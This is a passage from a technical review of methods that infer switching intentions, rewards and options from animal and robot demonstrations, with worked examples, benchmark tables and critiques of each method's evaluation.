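In the M-step, the expected number of switches from cell 5 to cell 1 is 0.99, out of 2.45 steps on which one could have happened. The estimated probability of that switch therefore rises from 0.2 to 0.40. The probability of switching back falls to 0.03.

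The rewards change too. In cell 4, the cell-5 intention now has a weight of 0.93 on moving right and 0.06 on moving left, a ratio of about 15.5 to 1, up from 9 to 1 in the initial guess. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, the difference between the two Q-values is the logarithm of this ratio, 2.74. Subtracting from each Q-value the discounted value of the state its action leads to gives the difference between the two immediate rewards. Zhu and colleagues' solver, inverse action-value iteration, does this for every state by solving linear equations. EM then returns to the E-step with the new values.

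### What makes the reward change

The main methods differ in what they allow to drive a switch. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, have no discrete switches at all. Their method, DIRL, mixes K "goal maps", each of which assigns a reward to every state:

$$r_t(s) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_{k,t}\, u_k(s), \qquad \alpha_{k,t} = \alpha_{k,t-1} + \epsilon_{k,t}$$

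Here uₖ is a map, αₖ,ₜ is its weight at time t, and ε is Gaussian noise, so the weights drift gradually. Gradual drift suits influences such as thirst and fatigue, which Ashwood and colleagues expect to change slowly compared with individual decisions. The model also has fewer parameters to estimate. With 127 states, 20 time steps and two maps, it has 294 instead of 2,540.

But all the recordings share one set of weights. If one mouse turns for home after five seconds and another after fifteen, DIRL has to fit a single schedule to both. Ashwood and colleagues therefore used a clustering algorithm to select similar trajectories before fitting.

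HIQL gives each recording its own sequence of intentions. However, its Markov chain is memoryless, so in the model a mouse that has been drinking for a minute is no more likely to stop than one that has just started.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors*, Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025) made the switching probability depend on the animal's current position as well as its current intention. Their method, SWIRL (unrelated to an earlier method of that name by Krishnan and colleagues), also lets the reward depend on the last L positions. In a simulated grid where water was available only once per visit, only the version with both additions recovered the rewards accurately.

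The drawback is a larger state space. On data from mice in a labyrinth, SWIRL took 15 to 30 minutes to fit with L = 2 and two to three hours with L = 4, though the two fits ran on different processors.

Sheng and colleagues replaced the chain with a recurrent neural network, which processes the recording one step at a time and carries a learned summary forward. In principle, the network can learn how much history matters. Their model, known as PRISM, computes the probability of intention k at step i, called its responsibility, as

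$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{recording}) = \frac{w_{i,k}\, \pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_j w_{i,j}\, \pi_j(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

Here wᵢ,ₖ is the weight the network assigns to intention k after processing the recording up to step i, where its input is an observation φᵢ. The other factor, πₖ, is the probability of the observed action under that intention. The move out of cell 5 is forced, so it has probability 1 under both intentions, and the responsibilities equal the network's output.

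This formula explains why PRISM's E-step takes less computation. In a Markov chain, the probability of each intention depends on the previous intention, so the forward pass considers K predecessors for each of K intentions at every step. A recording of n steps takes on the order of nK² operations. In PRISM, the network's output depends on the recording but not on the hidden intentions, so once the network has run, the intentions at different steps are independent and the formula takes only nK evaluations. For 500 steps and three intentions, that is 1,500 instead of 4,500.

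The saving makes little practical difference at that size. On the labyrinth data, PRISM's E-step took 0.03 seconds of a 1.92-second iteration, and most of the rest went into solving for the rewards.

Independence also removes the chain's built-in tendency for intentions to persist. The network can learn persistence from the data, but for the labyrinth Sheng and colleagues added two penalties for changing its output from one step to the next, which partly explains why the segments there are smooth.

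### Mice in a labyrinth

All four groups tested their methods on recordings from an experiment by Rosenberg and colleagues. Ten water-restricted mice moved freely through a dark labyrinth of 127 nodes for seven hours. A port at one end node gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

| Method | What drives a change of reward | Labyrinth recordings | Names given to the rewards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
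| DIRL | time since the start | 200 short, similar trajectories | water, home |
| HIQL | previous intention | 200 short trajectories | thirsty, tired |
| SWIRL | previous intention and position | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | water, home, explore |
| PRISM | network's summary of the recording | 238 trajectories of 500 steps | water, home, explore |

DIRL's water map dominated at first, and the home state became the more rewarding one after about six seconds. HIQL found a similar progression and predicted held-out trajectories better than DIRL. Zhu and colleagues concluded that a step function probably describes the mice's changing intentions better than a smooth one. But some of HIQL's advantage may come from something other than discrete switching, because in their simulated grid it beat DIRL even when each method had only one reward and neither could switch. Adding a second intention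 helped HIQL much more than DIRL, which is better evidence for discrete switching.

The longer recordings are a harder test because each one can contain several trips. Ke and colleagues did not give SWIRL the water port's location, yet visits to the port consistently fell near the end of segments that they labeled "water". Simpler versions of SWIRL produced some "water" segments with no visit. In the "explore" mode, the inferred reward at the port was 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying, which makes sense when the port has just run dry. This agreement with the experiment's layout is good evidence that SWIRL found real regularities in the mice's movements.

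Sheng and colleagues then compared PRISM with SWIRL on the 238 long trajectories, giving each method three intentions. They measured log-likelihood on held-out recordings, where values closer to zero are better. PRISM scored −0.65, SWIRL −0.73 and a model with a single reward −0.87. If these are natural logarithms averaged over steps, as their size suggests, the typical probability of the mouse's actual move was 0.52 for PRISM, 0.48 for SWIRL and 0.42 for the single-reward model. Guessing at random among four actions would give 0.25.

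SWIRL used the last two positions in this comparison. Ke and colleagues had found that three or four fitted better, so −0.73 is not SWIRL's best result. Sheng and colleagues did not run HIQL or DIRL on these data, but Ke and colleagues had found that a memoryless chain equivalent to HIQL fitted worse than the full SWIRL.

### Does PRISM see the action it has to predict?

A more serious concern is the input to PRISM's network, φᵢ, which consists of the current state and action in the gridworld and labyrinth tests. The network therefore receives the mouse's move before it weights the intentions that are supposed to predict that move.

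This is reasonable when the purpose is to label a finished recording, since the action is evidence about the intention (although the responsibility formula then counts it twice). It is not reasonable when the purpose is to measure prediction. The natural score for a step would be the logarithm of

$$\sum_k w_{i,k}\, \pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)$$

If φᵢ includes aᵢ, this quantity is not a probability of the action. For example, if a walker in the corridor chooses each move by tossing a coin, the best average score from valid probabilities is log 0.5, or −0.69 per move. But a network that receives each move as input can select the cell-5 intention when the move is right and the cell-1 intention when it is left. It then scores log 0.9, or −0.11, on every move, but the values it gives to right and left add up to 1.8 instead of 1.

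Sheng and colleagues do not give the formula for their test score. If they used this sum, PRISM's −0.65 is not comparable with a standard SWIRL score, which Ke and colleagues compute without using the current action to choose the intention. Testing on held-out recordings does not fix this, because the network also receives the actions in those recordings.

Access to the current action does not guarantee a high score. In one of Sheng and colleagues' comparisons, a transformer, another kind of neural network, received the same input and scored −0.87, no better than a model with a single reward. PRISM's lead may therefore be partly or wholly real. Rerunning the test with the previous action in place of the current one would show how much of it is. Until then, the labyrinth comparison does not establish that PRISM predicts mouse behavior better than SWIRL.

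### Frustration and robot arms

The frustration gridworld tests whether PRISM can learn a switch that depends on accumulated experience. A simulated demonstrator on a 5-by-5 grid heads for one corner but may give up and return to the start. Each encounter with a barrier adds 1 to a hidden counter c, and the probability of changing intention is

$$\min(0.15c,\ 0.9)$$

The probability of switching is 0.15 after one encounter and 0.6 after four, and the count of encounters resets to zero after a switch. A chain whose state is only the current intention cannot represent this rule.

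With 1,024 trajectories, PRISM had the highest test log-likelihood, and in an example that Sheng and colleagues plotted, its inferred intention changed sharply after repeated barrier encounters. The likelihood result has the same problem as the labyrinth score, but they also measured how far the inferred rewards were from the true ones. For the "abandon" intention, PRISM's average error was 5.60, against 6.12 for HIQL and 6.74 for a single-reward method that used the same solver. For the "goal" intention, the single-reward method had the lowest error at 2.06, against 2.40 for PRISM and 2.51 for HIQL, although Sheng and colleagues claim that PRISM had the lowest error for both intentions. PRISM's advantage over HIQL was also small compared with the variation between test runs.

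Sheng and colleagues next applied PRISM to BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm. They reduced the camera images to 2,048 discrete states and the arm's movements to 32 actions. With four intentions, PRISM divided the recordings into phases that the researchers named "approach/depart", "grasp", "carry" and "idle". The boundaries were consistent across different objects and settings.

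These phases could be useful for organizing robot data, but they are weak evidence of four goals. Approaching an object and moving away from it share a label even though they are opposite aims, which suggests that PRISM grouped these steps by type of movement. "Idle" covers minor adjustments and need not correspond to any goal. A method that only clustered similar movements might find much the same phases, so the result does not show that rewards are needed to explain them.

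### From a good fit to an intention

In all of these studies, the researchers decided how many intentions to report. Zhu and colleagues chose two for the labyrinth using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalizes extra parameters. Ke and colleagues found that SWIRL's fit improved up to four intentions, but they kept three for simplicity because the fourth mostly split exploration into two similar modes. PRISM's score on the same data kept rising, from −0.65 with three intentions to −0.52 with six. On the robot recordings it rose from −1.17 with four to −0.82 with six, but Sheng and colleagues stopped at four because the additional segments became too brief to interpret. If the network can use the current action to select an intention, extra intentions also give it more ways to match that action, so the rising scores are weak evidence of how many goals there were.

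Choosing K this way is not necessarily a flaw, and Zhu and colleagues defend it as a way for researchers to set the level of abstraction that interests them. But it means that the finding that the mouse has three intentions partly reflects the researchers' choice. A finer analysis could divide the trip to the water port into several stages without contradicting the three-intention analysis.

Naming the modes is a further step of interpretation. Ke and colleagues call a mode "home" after its destination, the entrance. Zhu and colleagues call a similar mode "tired", which proposes a cause, but neither model measures fatigue. A mouse that left because it was no longer thirsty could produce the same path.

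Zhu and colleagues' other mouse experiment has the same difficulty. Nine mice chose between two water spouts, and once they had learned which one gave water, the experimenters switched it. Two or three intentions fitted the data reasonably well, and the researchers chose three because that was easier to interpret biologically. In the mode they called "exploration", a mouse chose the opposite spout from last time whether or not it had just received water. This mode was most common soon after the rewarded spout changed, which is consistent with exploration. But a simple habit of alternating after an unexpected failure could look similar.

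Discrete labels may also impose boundaries that the animal's behavior does not have. In *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025) represent behavior as a changing mixture of shared components, so a mouse can, for example, turn and groom at once. Their case against discrete labels is strongest for continuous body movements. For maze navigation, they still assume that the mouse switches among separate strategies, although these strategies share components.

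Physiological measurements can provide evidence for inferred rewards beyond how well a model fits the movements used to infer them. Ke and colleagues applied SWIRL to data from mice that wandered in an empty arena while researchers recorded dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. The model identified five modes, whose inferred rewards correlated with the dopamine signal at 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. The dopamine recordings therefore give moderate support to two of the modes and almost none to one.

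## Learning options by expectation-maximization and adversarial training

A method that infers switching rewards must determine the behavior each candidate reward would produce. Hierarchical imitation learning avoids this by copying behavior directly. It learns a high-level policy that chooses options and, for each option, a policy that chooses actions. The hidden label at each step is the active option.

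### The likelihood of a demonstration

Daniel and colleagues (2016) showed how to learn such a policy by expectation-maximization. In *Multi-Level Discovery of Deep Options*, Fox, Stoica and colleagues (2017) adapted the approach to neural networks and called the result Discovery of Deep Options (DDO). In their model, the demonstrator draws an option o from the high-level policy η(o|s) and follows that option's policy, πₒ(a|s). In each new state, the option stops with probability ωₒ(s). If it stops, the demonstrator draws again from η and may get the same option.

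Let bₜ be 1 if an option stopped on arrival in state sₜ, and 0 if it continued. The joint probability of the actions, options and stops is

$$P(a, o, b \mid s) \propto \eta(o_0|s_0) \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(o_t, b_t \mid o_{t-1}, s_t) \prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi_{o_t}(a_t|s_t)$$

where

$$P(o_t, b_t \mid o_{t-1}, s_t) = \begin{cases} \omega_{o_{t-1}}(s_t)\, \eta(o_t|s_t) & \text{if } b_t = 1 \\ 1 - \omega_{o_{t-1}}(s_t) & \text{if } b_t = 0 \text{ and } o_t = o_{t-1} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

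The full likelihood also includes the environment's transition probabilities, but these do not depend on the options, so DDO can fit the options without a model of the environment.

Suppose there is a rightward option and a leftward option in the corridor. Each moves in its own direction with probability 0.9, and η chooses between them at random. The current guess is that the rightward option stops with probability 0.9 in cell 5, the leftward option stops with probability 0.9 in cell 1, and each stops with probability 0.1 in any other cell.

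For each option, the forward pass computes the joint probability that the option is active and that the demonstrator made the moves so far. After two moves, this is 0.387 for the rightward option and 0.007 for the leftward one. The backward pass computes the probability of the remaining moves given the active option, which is 0.304 for the rightward option and 0.600 for the leftward one. The products are 0.118 and 0.004, and normalizing them gives a probability of 0.97 that the rightward option was active on the second move. The last column of the table repeats the earlier calculation for a hidden Markov model.

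| Cell | Move | Rightward option active | Cell 5 as goal, if switching ignores the cell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | right | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 4 | right | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 5 | left (forced) | 0.07 | 0.49 |
| 4 | left | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| 3 | left | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| 2 | left | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The stopping rule determines the boundary that the hidden Markov model left ambiguous. The forced move still fits both options equally well, but the rightward option has probably stopped by then.

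The refitting step needs three quantities from these passes: uₜ(o), the probability that option o was active at step t; vₜ(o), the probability that it had just started; and wₜ(o), the probability that it was active and then continued. The gradient of the log-likelihood is

$$\sum_o \left[ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big( v_t \nabla \log \eta(o|s_t) + u_t \nabla \log \pi_o(a_t|s_t) \big) + \sum_{t=0}^{T-2} \big( (u_t - w_t) \nabla \log \omega_o(s_{t+1}) + w_t \nabla \log (1 - \omega_o(s_{t+1})) \big) \right]$$

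In the corridor, the rightward option was active on arrival in cell 5 with probability 0.966, and was both active and then stopped there with probability 0.953. Maximizing the likelihood given these labels would raise its stopping probability in cell 5 from 0.9 to 0.953/0.966 = 0.987. Daniel and colleagues carry out this maximization fully in every round. Fox and colleagues consider that infeasible for large networks, so DDO takes one gradient step in the same direction and then recomputes the labels.

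DDO can also build deeper hierarchies from the bottom up, treating the options it has already learned as actions for the next level. While learning each level, it can replace the high-level policy with a uniform choice among options. This lowers the likelihood. In the corridor, two perfect options give the demonstration probability 1 if η always picks the right one but only 1/4 if η picks at random, because the walker makes two choices. Fox and colleagues found that the simplification did little harm to the options. In a gridworld of four rooms, the lower-level options moved the agent between the upper and lower rooms or from side to side, and each higher-level option led to a particular room.

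Adding DDO's options to a reinforcement learner's actions sped up learning in four of five Atari games. This shows that the options help exploration by taking the learner to states that random actions seldom reach, but an option can do that without matching anything the demonstrator intended. DDO's labels for surgical recordings matched expert annotations with 72% accuracy, which is more direct evidence that the options match the demonstrator's intent. DDO requires the number of options in advance. *DDCO* (2017) extends it to continuous actions and chooses the number by cross-validation, keeping the one that best predicts demonstrations left out of the fitting.

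### When expectation-maximization finds the true options

EM improves the fit in each round but can stop at a poor solution. *Provable Hierarchical Imitation Learning via EM* (Zhang and Paschalidis, 2020) proved the first guarantee for learning options from states and actions alone. It also corrected an error in Daniel and colleagues' algorithm, which ignored the information in later states about the current option.

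Their result bounds the distance between the estimated parameters after n rounds, θ⁽ⁿ⁾, and the true ones, θ*:

$$\lVert \theta^{(n)} - \theta^* \rVert \le \kappa^n \lVert \theta^{(0)} - \theta^* \rVert + \frac{\Delta}{1 - \kappa}$$

With unlimited data, each round would multiply the error by at most κ. Δ is the extra error per round from using a finite recording, and with high probability, a long enough recording makes it as small as desired. If κ = 0.5, Δ = 0.01 and the initial error is 1, the bound after ten rounds is about 0.021. Getting the bound below 0.02 would require more data to reduce Δ, however many rounds are run.

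The guarantee depends on strong assumptions. The demonstrator must use options of the assumed form, and their number must be known. The states, actions and options must be finite, and every choice must have nonzero probability. The recording must begin after the demonstrator has settled into a steady pattern, and the initial guess must be close to the truth. The theorem also requires κ < 1 and a likelihood surrogate with a single, well-defined peak, so it excludes cases in which different option models produce identical behavior.

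Zhang and Paschalidis also had to alter the options model slightly. In their version, an option that would otherwise continue has a small, known probability of being replaced by a random one. This helps the influence of the starting option fade over time, which simplifies the proof.

Zhang and Paschalidis illustrated the theorem with four positions in a row and two options, one for heading to each end. Only three numbers were unknown, and the initial guess for each was within 0.1 of the true value. With recordings of 5,000 to 10,000 steps, the average error fell exponentially at first, and longer recordings gave better estimates. After about 300 rounds the error rose slightly because some runs converged to bad solutions. Even in this small example, they could not verify that κ < 1. The theorem therefore explains why EM can work, but gives little assurance that it will work for a neural network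 with thousands of parameters and a random starting point.

### One option for everything, or a new one at every step

Option learning often fails by using a single option for the whole task or by switching options at almost every step. In DDO's model, both amount to a single fixed policy. If every option stops after one step, the state alone determines the probabilities of the next option, and therefore of the next action.

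The likelihood penalizes both failures in the corridor, where no fixed policy gives the walk a probability above 0.0625. But it does not penalize them when a fixed policy explains the demonstrations as well as options do. This is a problem for some popular benchmarks, whose demonstrations come from a simulated robot trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. Such a robot usually follows one fixed policy, so there are no true options to recover.

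A good task score can also hide both failures. *Discovering Hierarchies Using Imitation Learning From Hierarchy Aware Policies* (Deshpande, Kamarthi and Ravindran, 2018) therefore proposes examining the options themselves. Its measures include when options stop and a distance based on the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A method has not found a useful decomposition if nearly all its options stop after one step or if they choose nearly the same actions.

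### Adversarial imitation

DDO is a form of behavioral cloning, so it learns to predict the demonstrator's actions in the states the demonstrator visited. A small mistake can take the learner to a state that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Adversarial imitation reduces this problem by letting the learner practice in the environment. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. The discriminator's output serves as the learner's reward, which is higher for behavior that resembles the demonstrations.

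GAIL's target is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a \mid \pi)$$

*Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) states the whole objective in one line:

$$\min_\pi \; D_{JS}(\rho_\pi, \rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi)$$

Here ρ_E is the demonstrator's occupancy measure, D_JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (another measure of how much two distributions differ), and H(π) is a bonus for randomness in the policy.

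GAIL returns a policy but, as *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out, it does not recover the reward function. Once the learner's behavior matches the demonstrator's, the best discriminator cannot distinguish the two and gives every state-action pair the same score, so its scores cannot be used to infer goals.

### Making the options matter

Plain GAIL has no options. If a researcher simply adds an option label as an input to the policy, the learner can ignore it. Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Directed-Info GAIL*, discourage this with a term that rewards behavior from which an observer could infer the current option:

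$$L = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[\log q(o_t \mid o_{1:t-1}, \tau_{1:t})\right] + H(o)$$

The network q estimates the current option from the earlier options and the trajectory so far, τ₁:ₜ. An ordinary mutual-information term would use the whole trajectory, including the future, which is unavailable when the learner chooses its next option. Using only the past turns the measure into directed information.

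Training has two stages. In the first, one network assigns an option to each step of the demonstrations, and another predicts the action from the state and the option. In the second, the researchers freeze the option assignments and train the policy adversarially with the information term.

With 50 demonstrations, the method scored 3,662 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The cloned policy from the first stage scored 499, and GAIL without options scored 3,623. On Walker, which has two legs, the scores were 5,084, 1,550 and 4,858. Most of the improvement over cloning therefore came from adversarial training rather than the options. The options' main benefit was dividing the motion into phases such as jumping, mid-air and landing.

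A harder test used 500 demonstrations of a simulated robot arm picking up an object and moving it to a target. Directed-Info GAIL correctly divided the demonstrations into picking and placing, but the learner repeatedly reached the object and failed to grasp it. Plain GAIL failed at the task too. When Sharma and colleagues also trained the policy to copy the demonstrated actions directly, Directed-Info GAIL's average return improved from −11.74 to −9.47, while GAIL with the same addition scored −12.05. The option label may have helped because the states just before and just after a grasp look almost alike.

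Another of their tests resembles the corridor. The demonstrator draws a circle clockwise and then retraces it counterclockwise, so it takes two different actions at each point. With two options, the method at first divided the drawing into semicircles. Sharma and colleagues considered this a valid solution but not the intuitive one, so they added a penalty for switching between options. Each option then drew in one direction, but the boundaries now partly reflect the researchers' idea of what the task's parts should be.

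### Matching options as well as actions

In Directed-Info GAIL, the policy's second stage cannot correct poor option assignments from the first. Jing, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Option-Aware Hierarchical Imitation Learning*, avoid this by updating both levels of the policy together. Their method, Option-GAIL, matches a larger occupancy measure that covers the state, the action, the current option and the previous option:

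$$\rho(s, a, o, o^-) = (1-\gamma) \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t P(s_t = s, a_t = a, o_t = o, o_{t-1} = o^-)$$

The demonstrations do not include options, so the method alternates between two steps, as in EM. The E-step infers the demonstrator's options using the current policy. The M-step trains the learner to match the demonstrations with those options added. Jing and colleagues proved that the procedure converges, and they report that it outperformed the methods they compared it with on a variety of tasks.

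Training can converge without learning useful options, because the option labels that the learner tries to match come from its own policy. If that policy uses one option for everything, the E-step assigns that option to every demonstrated step, and the learner's options then match those labels perfectly. Chen, Lan and Aggarwal (2022), in *Option-Aware Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control*, warn that Option-GAIL can degenerate in this way into a single, poorly performing policy, especially when the demonstrations have no option labels.

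Their own method, H-AIRL, combines Option-GAIL's joint training with an information term. They tested it on Hopper, Walker and AntPusher, in which a four-legged robot must push a box aside to enter a room. Removing the information term lowered the scores considerably, particularly on Hopper and AntPusher:

| Task | Demonstrator | H-AIRL | Without the information term | With a GAIL discriminator |
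| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 3,140 | 3,502 | 1,841 | 2,574 |
| Walker | 5,318 | 4,354 | 3,951 | 3,813 |
| AntPusher | 116.0 | 113.9 | 81.6 | 80.2 |

Each score is an average over only three training runs, and the scores of some weaker variants differed widely between runs. On AntPusher, for instance, the standard deviation without the information term was 39.8. The table shows that the term improves imitation but not how, because Chen and colleagues did not report how many options each version used.

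The information term could also encourage the opposite failure, constant switching between options. At each step, H-AIRL's version adds the unpredictability of the next option to a score for how easily an observer could identify that option afterwards. With two options, never switching scores 0 per step, switching 5% of the time scores at most 0.20, and choosing an option at random at every step can score as much as 0.69 if each option's actions are distinctive. The term therefore prevents one option from taking over, but other parts of the method have to limit switching.

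Chen and colleagues also found that GAIL and Option-GAIL fluctuated during training, and that Directed-Info GAIL did worse than GAIL without options. This conflicts with Sharma and colleagues' results, in which the latter two methods performed about equally well. Adversarial methods can be sensitive to their settings, so neither comparison shows which method is better in general.

### Which methods recover a reward?

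H-AIRL builds on adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which gives the discriminator a special form:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a|s)}$$

After training, f serves as the recovered reward. In H-AIRL, f also depends on the previous and current options, so it can reward switching options as well as taking actions. *Multi-task Hierarchical Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Tamboli and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to demonstrations of many tasks. This version, MH-AIRL, infers one task code for each demonstration and an option for each step. Demonstrations of different tasks can then contribute to the same skill, without labels for either the tasks or the skills.

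| Method | How it learns | What it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DDO | likelihood, by EM with gradient steps | policy with stopping rules |
| Directed-Info GAIL | cloning, then adversarial training | policy |
| Option-GAIL | adversarial training within EM | policy |
| H-AIRL | adversarial training within EM | policy and reward |
| MH-AIRL | as H-AIRL, with a code for each task | policy and reward for each task |

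However, a reward recovered this way need not reveal the demonstrator's goal. When AIRL succeeds, the discriminator cannot distinguish the learner from the demonstrator, so D = 1/2 and the formula gives f(s,a) = log π(a|s). In the corridor, if the walker goes right in cell 4 with probability 0.9, the reward there is log 0.9 = −0.11 for going right and log 0.1 = −2.30 for going left. These values do not identify cell 5 as the destination.

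Like a copied skill, this reward would still favor going right in cell 4 if the corridor beyond it were blocked. H-AIRL applies the same formula to pairs of options and actions, so its reward also captures which steps and switches are typical of the demonstrator, but not what they are for.

### Learning intentions without a discriminator

*IDIL* (Seo and Unhelkar, 2024) avoids adversarial training. It learns an action policy π(a|s,x), where x is the demonstrator's current intention, and an intention-transition policy ζ(x|s,x⁻), which gives the probability of each intention given the state and the previous intention x⁻. Like Option-GAIL, it aims to match the occupancy of states, actions and successive intentions, but it does this by matching the occupancies of (s, a, x) and (s, x, x⁻) separately. Seo and Unhelkar proved that this is enough, because the first determines the action policy and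 the second determines the transition policy.

Each round has three steps:

1. Find the most probable sequence of intentions for each demonstration under the current model.
2. Update the action policy, treating the intention as part of the state.
3. Update the transition policy, treating the choice of intention as an action.

The second and third steps are ordinary imitation problems, which IDIL solves with IQ-Learn, a method that fits Q-values directly to the demonstrations and the learner's own experience. Seo and Unhelkar proved that each round reduces an estimate of the matching error if the updates are small and certain approximations hold. This guarantees only a local optimum. IDIL also requires the number of intentions in advance and, like GAIL, requires interaction with the environment, up to six million steps in these tests. It returns a policy and a model of how intentions change,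 but no separate reward.

The main tests used simulated demonstrators with known intentions. In the landmark tasks, the demonstrator visits two to five landmarks in any order, with a reward of 10 for each new landmark and a penalty of 0.1 per step. In the first box task, the demonstrator carries boxes to a truck. Seo and Unhelkar generated 100 demonstrations for each of these tasks and trained on 50. For the second box task, they used 66 demonstrations by people working with a robot and trained on 44.

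| Task | Demonstrator | IQ-Learn, no intentions | Option-GAIL | IDIL, no labels | IDIL, 20% labeled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 landmarks | 15.2 | −2.6 | −10.5 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 3 landmarks | 22.3 | 6.1 | −11.3 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| 4 landmarks | 29.1 | −8.7 | −13.3 | 13.6 | 24.6 |
| 5 landmarks | 40.1 | −10.9 | −12.9 | 27.9 | 32.8 |
| Boxes, alone | −46.8 | −45.7 | −200 | −45.5 | −46.0 |
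| Boxes, with a robot | −67.6 | −65.6 | −200 | −68.3 | −68.2 |

IDIL clearly does best on the landmark tasks, where the demonstrator may take opposite actions in the same place. The figures overstate every method's performance, since each is the highest point on a learning curve, averaged over three runs. Option-GAIL's failure on the boxes may be weak evidence of how well it works in general. Seo and Unhelkar had to adapt its code to these tasks, and they suspect that the resulting large inputs made the discriminator hard to train.

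A high return does not mean that IDIL inferred the right intentions, since IQ-Learn matched the demonstrator's return on both box tasks without using intentions. In the landmark tasks, the state contains only the agent's position and IDIL retains only the previous intention, so with three or more landmarks it cannot keep track of every one it has visited. It could still earn a high return by visiting them all in a fixed circuit, without reproducing the demonstrator's free choice of order.

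Seo and Unhelkar therefore measured accuracy separately, as the share of steps in test demonstrations for which the model inferred the correct intention. They did this only for models that had received true labels for 20% of the training demonstrations:

| Task | Chance | Option-GAIL | IDIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 landmarks | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.93 |
| 5 landmarks | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Boxes, alone | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
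| Boxes, with a robot | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

On the first box task, IDIL performed as well as the demonstrator but misidentified the demonstrator's intention on 38% of steps. The IDIL paper reports no accuracy for training without labels, because the labels linked the model's intentions to the demonstrator's. Researchers could instead try every way of pairing the two sets of intentions and report the accuracy of the best match. Until someone does, IDIL's accuracy is evidence that it can learn intentions from partly labeled demonstrations, but not that it can discover them from behavior alone.

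IDIL also does nothing to make intentions persist, although Seo and Unhelkar note that people change their intentions less often than their actions. IDIL performed about as well as IQ-Learn, which does not model intentions, on simulated robots such as Hopper and Walker, where the demonstrations did not involve changing intentions.

### When people supply the options

Inferring options is unnecessary if a designer can write them down. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) programmed seven options (attack, flank, avoid, retreat, guard, tag and do nothing) for a game of capture-the-flag between teams of two robot boats. Human players chose among these with keys, so each demonstration recorded which option was active at every moment.

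Crowley and colleagues used 50 such games, 47 of them wins, to train a policy to choose options. It won 99 of 100 simulated games against a standard computer opponent. A policy trained on the steering commands from the same games won only 2. The difference shows how valuable good options can be, but the first policy had a large advantage because it only had to choose among working maneuvers, while the second had to learn to perform them.

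SPLASH also learns a reward. It plays games with the cloned policy while replacing some of its choices with random ones, and assumes that games with more random choices are worse. It discards any pair of games in which the final score contradicts this ranking, then fits a reward R so that the better game of each pair, j, tends to have the higher total:

$$P(j \text{ is better than } i) = \frac{e^{\sum_{s \in j} R(s)}}{e^{\sum_{s \in i} R(s)} + e^{\sum_{s \in j} R(s)}}$$

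Further terms favor rewards that change smoothly over time and that end higher than they started in a win and lower in a loss. The method learns a single reward for the whole game instead of one for each option. In simulation, this reward rose when the learner's team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did. This is limited evidence that the method can infer goals from behavior, because it already used the score to select its training data.

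Crowley and colleagues then ran three games with real boats on the Charles River in Boston. The team using their policy won one, lost one and tied one, and the current sometimes pushed its attacker out of bounds. The boats used the cloned policy, not one trained on the learned reward, so the games tested only the choice of options. Crowley and colleagues nevertheless present them as evidence that SPLASH can learn accurate rewards for realistic tasks.

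## Cutting demonstrations into skills

The methods so far infer labels together with a reward or a policy. A researcher can instead cut the recordings first, then infer a goal or learn a policy for each piece. This requires a criterion for where one skill ends and the next begins. In the corridor, the obvious place to cut is the turn at cell 5. The direction of movement changes there, and "right to the end, then left to the end" is a short description of the walk. Other recordings of the same task would turn there too, and an onlooker could easily name the two halves. Each of these observations underlies a family of segmentation methods.

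### Changes in the dynamics

In 2012, Niekum and colleagues segmented robot demonstrations with the beta-process autoregressive hidden Markov model (BP-AR-HMM). Each time step has a hidden label that selects a rule for predicting the next state as a linear function of recent ones. In the corridor, one rule could add 1 to the cell number and another subtract 1. The beta process is a prior that lets demonstrations share a library of rules, with no fixed limit on its size, while each demonstration uses only some of them. A demonstration of pouring and one of stirring could share a rule for reaching.

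The boundaries depend on which variables the model uses. If it predicts each position from the previous two, the rule "next = 2 × current − previous" fits walking in either direction. The model can then treat the turn at cell 5 as one bad prediction rather than as a boundary.

Hesitations and slips also change the dynamics, and transition state clustering filters them out by comparing demonstrations. According to the review *Gesture Recognition in Robotic Surgery* (2021), the method assumes that the order of actions is partly consistent across demonstrations and prunes segments that come from inconsistent motion.

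Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, used this kind of clustering to find subgoals. They model each subtask as a linear system with noise, $x_{t+1} = A_i x_t + w_t$, and look for moments when the matrix $A_i$ changes. They do not have to estimate the matrices:

1. Slide a short window along every recording and group the windows with a mixture of Gaussians. Within one component of the mixture, the expected next state is a linear function of the current one.
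2. Mark a transition wherever consecutive windows belong to different components.
3. Pool the states at which transitions occurred in all the recordings and cluster them. Each cluster defines a region, and the regions, in order of time, are the subgoals.

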